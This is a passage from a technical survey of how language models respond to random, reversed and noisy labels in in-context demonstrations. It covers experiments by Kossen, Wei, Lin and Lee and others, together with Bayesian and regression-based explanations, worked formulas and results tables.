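Both the ideal predictor and a real model can assign less probability to the right label long before their answer changes. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the log probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. They tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models on prompts of every length up to the maximum. This took little compute because a language model predicts every token of its prompt in a single pass, so its prediction for the tenth label is also its answer after nine demonstrations.

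At the maximum length, random labels lowered the average log probability of the right answer in almost every case where the model could do the task at all. For LLaMa-2 with 70 billion parameters, the drop was 0.51 nats on the sentiment dataset SST-2, which means the typical probability of the right label was about 40% lower than with correct demonstrations. The drop was 0.80 nats on news topics but only 0.04 on a paraphrase task. On SST-2, random labels worsened the probabilities of all the Falcon models, but only the one with 40 billion parameters lost much accuracy.

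Kossen and colleagues think the 2022 experiment missed most of this because it measured no probabilities, stopped at 16 demonstrations and included only one model above 20 billion parameters. They also suspect that some of its tasks were too hard for the models.

Random labels also made the models less certain. The mixture of only A and B doesn't predict this, because its predictions usually stay confident even after many random labels. The closest-task rule predicts it if pretraining also included text with labels unrelated to the inputs. The posterior would then settle on that task, and the model would answer with about even odds. Kossen and colleagues similarly suggest that a capable model may detect that the answers are random and imitate this.

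They also built a task that no model could have memorised, using private messages that two of them had sent each other. The models had to identify who wrote each message. All but one did better than guessing, and the larger ones did best. A model may learn from pretraining that people have different writing styles, but it cannot learn these two people's styles that way. This result is the clearest evidence here for task learning. A Bayesian account can still accommodate it, but only if its mixture contains a continuous range of possible writers instead of a finite list of known tasks.

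### Reversed labels in larger models

Reversed labels show whether a model will give up a familiar meaning for a new one, which random labels can't show because they contain no new meaning to adopt. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested reversed labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), with 16 demonstrations per class and six datasets with two labels each. They flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversed labels would score far below 50%.

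The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Swapping every answer would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of that from a full swap. The original GPT-3 models fell only to chance accuracy, even at 175 billion parameters. Among Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size, the lowest accuracy was 31%. In general, accuracy fell much further in larger models than in small ones.

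Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override what they learned about a label in pretraining. This is hard to explain as task recognition in Pan and colleagues' narrow sense, because the models clearly used the pairing of inputs and labels. It fits the broader Bayesian sense if "sentiment with the labels swapped" has some weight in the pretraining mixture. A larger model might then follow reversed labels because it approximates the ideal predictor better or because it has learned more such tasks, but the experiment doesn't show which.

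The same study also replaced the usual labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing with 8 or 62 billion parameters and did well only with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning seems to have made the PaLM models better at learning new labels, but also more likely to keep the usual meanings of familiar ones. The tuned version of the smallest PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the original when the labels were "foo" and "bar". With reversed labels, none of the tuned PaLM models fell below chance. Tuning doesn't always make models keep the usual meanings, since text-davinci-002, which belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned family, followed reversed labels closely.

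Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore reversed labels and large models fully adopt them. In their experiments, even fairly small models changed their predictions when the labels were reversed. Large models predicted the reversed labels better than chance, but never became as confident in them as in the usual ones. This gap levelled off instead of closing, and instructions explaining the reversal helped only at first. They conclude that demonstrations cannot remove the effect of preferences learned in pretraining.

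An ideal predictor for A and B would eventually become as confident in B as it had been in A, so the plateau doesn't fit that mixture. The plateau would fit a mixture in which reversed conventions appear only in noisier text. If the closest available task followed the reversed convention 70% of the time, the model's confidence would stop rising at 70%, however many consistent demonstrations it saw. Nobody has checked whether pretraining text is like that, and until someone does, a Bayesian account can explain a plateau or its absence equally well.

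Order effects are harder to explain this way. When Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and reversed demonstrations, the models leaned towards whichever kind of label came last. With independent demonstrations, the order shouldn't matter. A pretraining mixture could produce the effect if its documents sometimes changed convention partway through, because recent examples would then be the better guide.

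### Why size might increase sensitivity to noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of size in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024). Their first setting is linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of input features plus noise. A small model has room for only the most important feature directions, while a larger model also uses less important ones.

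Ordinary regression shows why this matters. If a predictor fits r directions to k examples, label noise with variance σ² adds roughly

σ² r / k

to its squared error. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.05 for a model using five directions and 0.5 for one using fifty. The smaller model pays for its stability by missing whatever signal lies in the other 45 directions. If those directions contain little signal, it can come out ahead when the labels are noisy.

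The second setting is sparse parity, in which the label depends on whether two hidden yes-or-no features agree. For example, the sentiment of a short sentence can depend on whether it contains a word of praise and whether it contains "not". Here too, Shi and colleagues argue that larger models cover more features, including less important ones, and are more sensitive to noise.

The regression theory explains sensitivity to random errors better than it explains reversed labels. Reversing every label in a regression problem changes the weights w to −w. If the two were equally common in pretraining, a model of any size would fit −w, since nothing would favor w. A small language model that keeps calling a good film "positive" after 32 reversed demonstrations must have some bias toward the word's usual meaning. This bias is the prior in the account based on task recognition, and it is missing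 from the regression theory, which describes task learning.

Larger models don't always rely less on pretraining, either. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL write rules for tasks such as spotting unhealthy comments. In the simplest version, GPT-4o's best rule was right about 68.6% of the time, whether or not the model had seen 30 demonstrations. The models' prior knowledge was hard to override even with flipped labels. The prompts described the task, so the models could recognise it without demonstrations. Writing a general rule may also rely more on prior knowledge than choosing the next label does.

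### Eight smaller models and a metric that is always zero

The claim that small models cannot follow reversed labels returned in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, the November 2025 paper mentioned earlier. It covers eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight tasks, with one to eight demonstrations per prompt. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The paper defines this as the share of answers that are correct and also match the reversed label:

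P(answer = true label and answer = reversed label).

The reversed label always differs from the true one, so no answer can match both. Every model therefore scores zero on this metric, whether it follows the reversed labels, ignores them or guesses, and the score can't be used to tell these behaviors apart.

The paper's accuracy figures are informative, however. On SST-2, they were as follows:

| Model | 8 correct | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed |
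|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 76.1% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
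| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

The models tested on SST-2 did not ignore reversed labels. With eight reversed demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the reversed label in 52.6% of its usable answers. SST-2 has only two labels, so every usable wrong answer is the reversed label.

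On its own, 52.6% doesn't prove that a model has adopted the new meaning, because guessing would score about the same. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence because it gave the reversed label 62.6% of the time on SST-2, well above guessing, and was usually right with correct demonstrations. Mistral-7B gave the reversed label 63% of the time on a second set of film reviews.

Parameter count alone can't explain these results. Gemma-3-4B's results hardly changed, while those of the 1-billion and 12-billion versions changed more. With 32 reversed demonstrations, the original GPT-3 fell only to chance on its six tasks. The base Llama-3.1-8B, with less than a twentieth of the parameters, fell below chance on SST-2 with eight. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but newer training methods or more training data probably matter as well as size. In five of the eight tasks, the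 base Llama model lost more accuracy to reversed labels than the instruction-tuned version did, which agrees only loosely with the results for PaLM.

The base model's accuracy crosses 50% somewhere between four and eight reversed demonstrations. With prior odds of 99 to 1, the mixture of A and B would switch at three. If each label still changed the odds by a factor of 9, a switch between four and eight would imply prior odds between about 6,600 to 1 and 43 million to 1. But the ideal predictor switches for all test reviews at once, so its accuracy under any one prompt should be close to either 90% or 10%. An average of 37.4% could come from a mixture of such prompts or from intermediate accuracy under every prompt, and the published averages don't distinguish the two.

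Tasks with more than two labels support the paper's thesis better than its headline metric does. In the news-topic task, the demonstrations replaced each of the four labels with the next one in a fixed cycle. The instruction-tuned Llama gave the right label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8% of the time, close to the 18.7% expected if its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong labels. So the demonstrations caused errors but taught the model little about the new rule. Task recognition is a plausible explanation, because swapping two opposites is surely more common in ordinary text than rotating four news categories. Eight demonstrations also include only about two examples of each category.

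### Models without attention

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared seven language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some were transformers, which use attention to let each token draw directly on earlier ones. Others were state-space models, which pass information along in a memory of fixed size, or hybrids of the two. Adding demonstrations lowered accuracy in all three kinds of model when at most a quarter of the labels were correct, and raised it in most of the models when three quarters were correct.

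The mixture of A and B predicts this, with the crossover near one half. In a second experiment, the demonstrations consistently replaced each label with another, and an answer counted as correct if it followed the new rule. All seven models did better with demonstrations than without, and those with attention improved the most. Again, models of about a billion parameters did not ignore reversed labels.

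The gains alone don't show how well the models learned the new rule. Without demonstrations, a model follows the labels' usual meanings and so scores well below chance on the replaced labels. If the demonstrations only confused it into guessing, its score would still rise. Ruling this out would require scores above chance as well as gains.

Wang, Tse and Zhu also searched the models for function vectors, patterns of internal activity that represent a task. They averaged the output of selected parts of the network over many prompts for one task, then added the result to the model's internal activity as it processed a prompt with no demonstrations. This made most of the models more accurate on tasks such as naming a country's capital, which is direct evidence that recognition can work without any pairs in the prompt. The effect was much less reliable for classification tasks such as sentiment,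 and it made one transformer worse. Mamba2, one of the state-space models, hardly responded to the intervention, although it behaved similarly to the other models when given wrong labels.

### Correct labels that look reversed

In 2026 experiments by Qiu and colleagues, correctly labelled demonstrations lowered accuracy in a setup closely related to reversed labels. For sentiment, they changed a review such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" into "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed its label from positive to negative. The new label is correct, but for a model that relies mostly on the word "wonderful", the demonstration would amount to praise with a negative label, as in a reversed prompt.

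With 32 demonstrations, all altered in this way, accuracy on unaltered SST-2 reviews fell from 100.0% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.9% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed at 100% for Llama-3.1-70B. Similarly, among newer models, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 dropped from 99.8% to 83.2%, while the 31-billion-parameter version stayed above 99%. Qwen3.5 lost 8 points at 2 and 9 billion parameters but less than 1 point at 27 billion.

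Smaller models are generally more vulnerable to correctly labeled negated demonstrations, whereas reversed labels tend to affect larger models more. Both findings make sense if larger models process the demonstrations more accurately. They would then treat a correct label on a negated sentence as correct and a reversed label as evidence of a reversed task. Qiu and colleagues similarly propose that many negated demonstrations make reversing the sentiment look like part of the task. Task recognition can therefore explain both findings, provided that the evidence for the task is the prompt as the model represents it. Size doesn't fully predict vulnerability, since Llama-2-70B lost more accuracy than the 13-billion version.

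As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced the reviews with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east." This lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy only to 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's to 95.1%, so losing relevant examples did less harm than seeing misleading ones. Accuracy also depended on the position of the altered demonstrations, not just their number, and the effect of position differed between the models. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations altered, Llama-2-7B did worse when the altered ones came last (58.1%) than when their positions were random (72.9%). Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first.

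### Correcting labels before prompting

One way to limit any harm from wrong labels is to correct them before the model sees them. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 to read ten demonstrations at once and write out corrected labels. They trained it on a clean tenth of the training data, to which they added errors, and then gave the corrected demonstrations to a larger model. On a paraphrase task with half the labels flipped, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 67.4% with correction and 52.5% without. Correction also beat simpler methods, such as dropping suspicious demonstrations or moving them to the start of the prompt. The paper did not test the obvious alternative of using only the clean tenth as demonstrations, so the corrector's practical value is hard to judge.

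The results give mixed evidence for task recognition. Without correction, flipping 20% of the labels cut GPT-Neo's score on the paraphrase task by about 8 points, although two wrong labels out of ten should hardly affect the choice between A and B. A likely reason is that the demonstrations closely resembled the test input. A model that copies the label of the nearest example instead of recognizing the task will copy wrong labels too. On a sentiment task with five labels, however, the corrector reduced the share of correct labels from 90% to 67%, and GPT-Neo still did better with the corrected prompt (36.8% against 33.6%). Perhaps most of the corrector's mistakes were small, such as "good" for "great", and the model could still recognize the task from the prompt.

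## Lin and Lee: when more wrong demonstrations start to win

A posterior over a finite list of tasks can only reweight those tasks, not adjust them. If 30% of the labels in a prompt are wrong, the posterior concentrates on the closest task, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't change the prediction. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, replaced the list with clusters of similar tasks. An ideal predictor for such a mixture first identifies the right cluster. As the prompt grows, it then moves away from the cluster's centre and towards whatever function the labels follow. If the labels are wrong, this shift eventually undoes the benefit of identifying the right cluster.

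### Clusters of regression tasks

Lin and Lee chose linear regression because it gives an exact formula for the posterior. An input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. Each pretraining sequence comes from three kinds of draw, where N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b:

1. Pick cluster m with probability π_m, then draw a task from it, consisting of an input mean μ from N(μ_m, σ_μ²) and coefficients w from N(w_m, σ_w²).
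2. Draw each input x from N(μ, σ_x²).
3. Draw its label y from N(w·x, σ_y²).

Film reviews might form one cluster, with praise raising the rating by somewhat different amounts on different websites. Laboratory reports might form another, with different inputs and a different rule. The width σ_w measures how much the rules within a cluster differ. If σ_w and σ_μ are both zero, each cluster contains a single task and the mixture is again a finite list. This is the only case that Wies and colleagues' guarantee covers.

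Most of what follows depends on two ratios, δ_w = σ_w²/σ_y² and δ_μ = σ_μ²/σ_x². The first compares the width of a cluster with the label noise in pretraining, and the second makes the same comparison for the inputs.

### Re-weighting and shifting

After k demonstrations, the posterior is still a mixture of Gaussian clusters, one for each original cluster. The ideal prediction for a test input x is

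ŷ = x · Σ_m π̃_m w̃_m,

where π̃_m is the cluster's new weight and w̃_m its new centre.

The change in weights is task recognition. For very narrow clusters it follows the same rule as for a finite list, and the log odds of cluster α over cluster β increase by

Σ_i (‖μ_β − x_i‖² − ‖μ_α − x_i‖²) / 2σ_x² + Σ_i [(y_i − w_β·x_i)² − (y_i − w_α·x_i)²] / 2σ_y².

The first sum is the evidence from the inputs, including the test input, and the second is the evidence from the labels. With wider clusters, both sums level off. If the labels follow coefficients w*, the second sum approaches (‖w_β − w*‖² − ‖w_α − w*‖²) / 2σ_w². Near that limit, the predictor's estimate of the coefficients is almost exact, and more examples cannot help identify which cluster the coefficients came from.

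The change in centres is task learning:

w̃_m = (I + δ_w Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ (w_m + δ_w Σ_i x_i y_i).

Every centre, including those of the wrong clusters, moves towards the coefficients that fit the prompt. In the limit they all reach w*, so it no longer matters which cluster has the most weight. Lin and Lee call it retrieval when the re-weighting dominates the prediction and learning when the shifting does. The two modes are therefore stages of one calculation, and a network that approximates the ideal predictor needs no mechanism for switching between them.

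### How many wrong labels a cluster can absorb

A one-dimensional example makes the role of the width clear. Let x be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let the rating be 1 for high and −1 for low. In the intended task, the rating matches the review, so the slope w is 1. Suppose the inputs have already identified the review cluster, which has its centre at 1, and the pretraining noise σ_y is 1. Now every demonstration in the prompt has a reversed label. With N = 1/δ_w, the formula for the new centre becomes

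slope after k reversed demonstrations = (N − k) / (N + k).

The cluster has the same effect as adding N correct demonstrations to the prompt. N is 100 for a tight cluster with σ_w = 0.1 and 4 for a wide one with σ_w = 0.5.

| Reversed demonstrations | Slope, tight cluster | Slope, wide cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.72 | −0.60 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −0.92 |
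| 400 | −0.60 | −0.98 |

The predicted rating has the right sign as long as k is below N. Halving the width of a cluster quadruples the number of reversed labels needed to change the sign. Noisier labels in pretraining also raise N, because they make each demonstration weaker evidence. If the cluster is a single point, as in a finite list, N is infinite and the slope stays at 1.

That tolerance holds only if no reversed cluster has the same inputs. If 1% of the reviews belonged to a cluster centred on −1, three reversed labels would be enough to flip the sign of the prediction, even with tight clusters. Re-weighting is much faster than shifting when a suitable cluster exists.

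Partial flipping has a milder effect. Flipping a random share r of the labels moves the slope towards 1 − 2r, which is positive whenever r is below one half. With 30% flipped, the slope falls towards 0.4, and the squared error against the intended rating rises from 0 to 0.36. The sign stays correct, however, so the zero-one loss doesn't rise.

### The theorem on biased labels

Lin and Lee's main theorem on wrong labels assumes that someone wants the model to use w_α, the centre of cluster α, but supplies labels that follow a different function, y_i = w*·x_i. They call these biased labels. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the intended answer w_α·x. For narrow enough clusters and a certain range of k, its average is below

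‖w_α − w*‖² (1 + dτ²) min{1, 4k²δ_w²(1 + τ²)²}
+ C₃ exp(−k[d_μ²/8σ_x² + u_w²τ²/8σ_y²])
+ C₄ exp(−√k/8),

where τ is the spread of the prompt's inputs.

The first term is the error from fitting the wrong labels. It grows with the square of kδ_w, up to a limit set by the distance between the intended function and the one in the prompt. The second term is the error from giving weight to the wrong clusters. It shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much closer the prompt is to cluster α than to any other cluster, in its inputs (d_μ²) and in its labels (u_w²). The third term accounts for the chance that the prompt's inputs are unrepresentative.

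As the number of demonstrations k grows, the bound first falls, while the second and third terms dominate, and then rises once the first term dominates. The rise becomes large when kδ_w is of order one, that is, when k is comparable to σ_y²/σ_w², which is N in the example.

An upper bound that rises does not prove that the error rises. The formula for the centres does, provided the error has first fallen low enough. As k grows, the prediction converges to w*·x, and the average loss to

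((w_α − w*)·μ*)² + τ²‖w_α − w*‖²,

where μ* is the mean of the prompt's inputs. If the cluster is tight, the loss drops far below this value while the predictor is still close to w_α, and it must then climb back up.

A variant of the theorem deals with random labels. It has two equally distant clusters that mirror each other and gives every demonstration the label 0, which favours neither. The inputs alone point to the right cluster. A small version of this set-up shows both phases. Put the clusters' slopes at 1 and −1 and their input means at 1 and −1, with equal priors, σ_x = 2 and σ_y = 1. Every input in the prompt is 1, so each one adds half a nat of evidence for the first cluster. For simplicity, the input means do not vary within a cluster. The squared error against the intended answer of 1 is then:

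| Demonstrations labelled 0 | Tight clusters (σ_w = 0.1) | Wide clusters (σ_w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

With tight clusters, the error is lowest at eight demonstrations and rises slowly afterwards. With wide clusters, the error never gets below 0.32, and by 16 demonstrations the prompt does more harm than good.

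The label 0 is only a rough substitute for random labels. Coin-toss ratings of 1 and −1 average 0, but a single prompt usually has more of one than the other, which can favour the wrong cluster. Lin and Lee list two main limitations, that their prompt labels are noiseless and that real pretraining tasks are non-linear and often have categories for answers. They checked numerically that the fall and rise survive label noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, when the pretraining noise was 1, but coin-toss ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

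The main theorem also excludes fully reversed labels. It assumes that all coefficient vectors have length one and that w* is closer to w_α than to the centre of any other cluster. If the labels were fully reversed, w* would be −w_α, which is as far from w_α as a vector of length one can be, so no other centre could be farther from w*. When τ is 1, the angle between w_α and w* must also be at most 90 degrees. The biased labels must therefore still agree with the right ones to some extent.

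The theorem's constants are too loose to predict a turning point. With two-dimensional inputs and τ = 1, the conditions on k cannot all hold for fewer than 63 demonstrations. The third term alone stays above the first term's upper limit until k reaches about 650, because C₄ is 48(1 + dτ²). The formulas for the weights and centres are a better guide to short prompts than the theorem.

### GPT-4 and sums that are one too high

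Lin and Lee looked for the same pattern in a real model by giving GPT-4 problems such as "48(?)73=122", in which the answer is always the sum plus one. The numbers being added were between 10 and 99, and the prompt did not name the operation. Ordinary addition is the familiar task, and "add, then add one" is the function the demonstrations follow. The last column below is calculated from the two error rates.

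| Demonstrations | Error against a + b | Error against a + b + 1 | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% | 1.9% |

The error relative to ordinary addition falls until there are two demonstrations and then rises, as the theory predicts. Part of the initial drop comes from GPT-4 attempting an answer at all, since without demonstrations it often replied that it could not answer because it did not know the operation. The later rise is clearer, with the share of answers equal to the sum plus one going from 4.1% at two demonstrations to 75.6% at eight.

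The result does not establish whether GPT-4 adjusted a familiar task or chose a rarer one. A model choosing from a finite list of tasks would switch in a similar way if the list included "sum plus one" with a small prior. In the simplest version of that model, though, the log odds of the new answer over the old one would grow by a constant amount per demonstration. In GPT-4's answers, they grew by 0.8 from the first demonstration to the second, then by about 1.3 per demonstration from the second to the fourth, 0.4 from the fourth to the eighth and only 0.05 from the eighth to the sixteenth. These log odds are calculated from shares of answers over many prompts, which can differ from the model's probabilities within any one prompt. Still, the later demonstrations clearly had much less effect than the early ones.

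### Random labels in longer prompts

Min and colleagues had found that random labels reduced performance only slightly in prompts of up to 32 demonstrations. Lin and Lee suspected that these prompts were too short for the second phase to appear. They used the same code to generate longer prompts for five classification datasets, including paraphrase detection, hate speech and the sentiment of poems. They tested Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 13B and 70B, and GPT-4, all of which accept more text than the models in the original experiment.

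The error began to rise as prompts with random labels grew longer. Any rise with correct labels came at a much larger number of demonstrations, so prompt length alone cannot explain the harm. This agrees with the losses Kossen and colleagues found at maximum prompt length.

It is harder to say which change in the posterior is responsible. In the Gaussian model, random labels pull the slope towards zero. Kossen and colleagues proposed that the model switches to a different task, answering at random. Either way, the predicted probabilities move towards even odds, so error rates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

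### When correct demonstrations first make things worse

The opposite pattern also occurs, with error rising after the first demonstrations and then falling as more are added. Lin and Lee call this early ascent. In OpenAI's original tests of GPT-3 on LAMBADA, accuracy was 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern in their synthetic data and attributed it to the distracting structure of the prompt. Lin and Lee propose that a few demonstrations can lead the model to retrieve the wrong task.

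They illustrate it with GPT-3.5. The prompt contained the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?". GPT-3.5 should have translated the second question into Korean, but it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. The demonstration was a correct translation, but its input looked like the start of a question-answering task.

In the one-dimensional version of Lin and Lee's model, two equally common clusters have opposite slopes and opposite input means. The prompt's inputs come from around the first cluster's mean, but its labels follow the second cluster's slope, so the first cluster is the wrong one. On average, each demonstration's input adds 2 nats to the log odds for the wrong cluster, and its correct label subtracts only 1 because the pretraining labels are noisy (σ_y = 2). The test input adds another 2, so the log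 odds after k demonstrations are about k + 2. At these average odds, the wrong cluster's weight rises from 88% with no demonstrations to 99.8% with four, and the predicted slope goes from −0.76 to −0.995, although the right slope is 1.

With a finite list, the error would never fall again, since each correct demonstration favours the wrong task by another nat. The clusters' width allows a recovery. Lin and Lee set this width to 0.05, so the wrong cluster's centre needs about 800 demonstrations to move from −1 to 0. They chose this case to separate the phases clearly. GPT-3's quick recovery on LAMBADA would require much wider clusters, or demonstrations that together provide better evidence for the right task than one does alone.

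The general theorem uses the closest-task rule. For narrow clusters, the first to dominate is the one that minimises

‖μ_m − μ*‖² / 2σ_x² + [((w_m − w*)·μ*)² + τ²‖w_m − w*‖²] / 2σ_y².

(The paper multiplies τ² by the dimension d, which seems to be a slip and makes no difference when d is 1.) If predicting from that cluster's centre gives a larger error than predicting with no demonstrations, then some number of correct demonstrations must increase the error. Lin and Lee also produced early ascent in small trained transformers, with a non-linear function and with discrete tokens, so the effect does not depend on linear regression.

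Inputs that suggest the wrong task may also explain some of the harm that Qiu and colleagues found from altered but correctly labelled demonstrations. The harm occurred in sentiment classification, logical reasoning and mathematical word problems, and was worse on harder tasks. But they varied the share of altered demonstrations, so their results do not show whether enough correct examples of the same kind would eventually undo the harm.

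### Later accounts of the switch

The weakening effect of later demonstrations is central to a model by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They consider only two possibilities, a target concept and everything else. If every demonstration fits the target, they write the log odds in its favour as

b + a·m + γk^(1−α).

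Here b is the log prior odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent α makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations, a discount they take from measured learning curves. The remaining term, a·m, describes activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity with strength m. Bigelow and colleagues treat this as a change in the prior. The target becomes the more likely concept at

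k* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

The discount delays the switch in the earlier example of tasks A and B, which had prior odds of 99 to 1 and a factor of 9 per label. The formula puts the switch at 2.1 demonstrations without a discount, 4.4 with α = 0.5, and 19 with α = 0.75.

It also means that one can't infer the prior from the switching point without knowing how quickly the evidence weakens. With the same factor of 9, a switch between four and eight reversed demonstrations would imply prior odds of at least 6,600 to 1 if every label counted in full, but only between about 80 to 1 and 500 to 1 with α = 0.5.

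One of their tests used sentences from financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" permuted. For prompts of up to 128 demonstrations, their model's predictions of the probability the language model would give the permuted label had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured values. The language model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt these labels than to change its answers in their yes-or-no tasks. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cross-validation held out steering strengths but not prompt lengths, so it does not test whether results from short prompts can predict results from long ones.

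An S-shaped curve also doesn't show that a model is choosing between two tasks. In the earlier example with one cluster, the slope had moved a fraction k/(N + k) of the way to its reversed value after k demonstrations, and that fraction also follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of k. Moreover, Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, and an average can change smoothly even if the answer under each prompt changes suddenly. They list the restriction to two concepts as a limitation.

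Fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further on examples of a task, can succeed where demonstrations alone do not. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this on a task where the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting alone did very badly, while fine-tuning did much better, especially when combined with demonstrations in the prompt. In Bayesian terms, fine-tuning can shift the prior, so the prompt needs to supply less evidence. The result is consistent with a prior clustered tightly around the usual meaning of "yes", but also with a prior over a finite list of tasks in which the swapped task was very rare.

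*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, also from 2025, attributes the two modes to different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. To test whether the modes work independently, the study disabled each set of heads on prompts with flipped labels. Separate heads would be compatible with Lin and Lee's single posterior, because a network could compute the weights in one place and the shifts in another, but they are not necessary for it. Wang and colleagues saw qualitatively similar learning curves for consistently replaced labels in state-space models, some of which have no attention heads at all.

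Another account attributes the switch to pretraining. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compare small transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the training tasks, so it can only choose among them. The generalising predictor has a continuous prior over the distribution those tasks came from, so it can fit new ones. They describe a trained network as a weighted average of the two predictors and argue that pretraining sets the weights in that average by trading off how well each predictor fits the data against how complex it is.

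For Lin and Lee, by contrast, the pretraining distribution is fixed and the ideal predictor moves from recognition to learning as the prompt gets longer. The accounts differ on the effect of a long prompt of wrong labels. A network close to the memorising predictor would settle on the nearest task it had seen, however many demonstrations followed, while one close to the generalising predictor would eventually fit the wrong labels, even if both networks' training data came from the same distribution.

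## Models trained from scratch: what label noise and task variety in pretraining do

The pretraining mixtures of finished language models differ in many unknown ways, so comparing these models reveals little about which part of the mixture makes them tolerate wrong labels. When researchers instead train small models from scratch on artificial tasks, they control how noisy the training labels are and how many tasks the mixture contains, and they can often write the ideal prediction as a short formula.

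### Noise in the training labels

In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on linear functions of 20 inputs. The correct label for x is w·x, where the entries of w and x come from a standard normal distribution. In some training runs they added normally distributed noise to the labels, with a standard deviation σ_train of up to 1. They tested every model on prompts whose labels had noise with standard deviation σ_test, and scored its answers against the noiseless w·x.

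When the noise in the prompt (σ_test) rose above 0.5, models trained with noise did clearly better than models trained with little or none. In cleaner prompts, training noise made little difference to the 12- and 6-layer models but made the 3-layer model notably worse.

The ideal predictor for such a mixture explains why noisy training helps. It is ridge regression, which fits the demonstrations but holds back from large coefficients:

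ŵ = (XᵀX + σ_train² I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs and y lists their labels. Take one direction in the space of inputs, and let λ be the sum of the squared inputs along it. The expected squared error of the coefficient in that direction is

(σ_train⁴ + λσ_test²) / (λ + σ_train²)².

Suppose σ_test is 1 and the demonstrations barely cover the direction, with λ = 0.1. A predictor trained on noiseless labels treats every label as exact, and its error is 10. Training with σ_train = 1 reduces the error to 0.91. If λ is 50, the error is about 0.02 either way. Training noise therefore matters most when there are about as many demonstrations as input dimensions, because the demonstrations then cover some directions poorly. If the prompt is clean, however, training noise raises the error at λ = 0.1 from zero to 0.83.

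The transformers trained without noise did better than this formula predicts. With about 20 demonstrations, ordinary least squares (the ideal method for noiseless training data) had large errors on noisy prompts, while the transformer's error kept falling. Apparently, a model that only approximates least squares can be more robust to noise than least squares itself.

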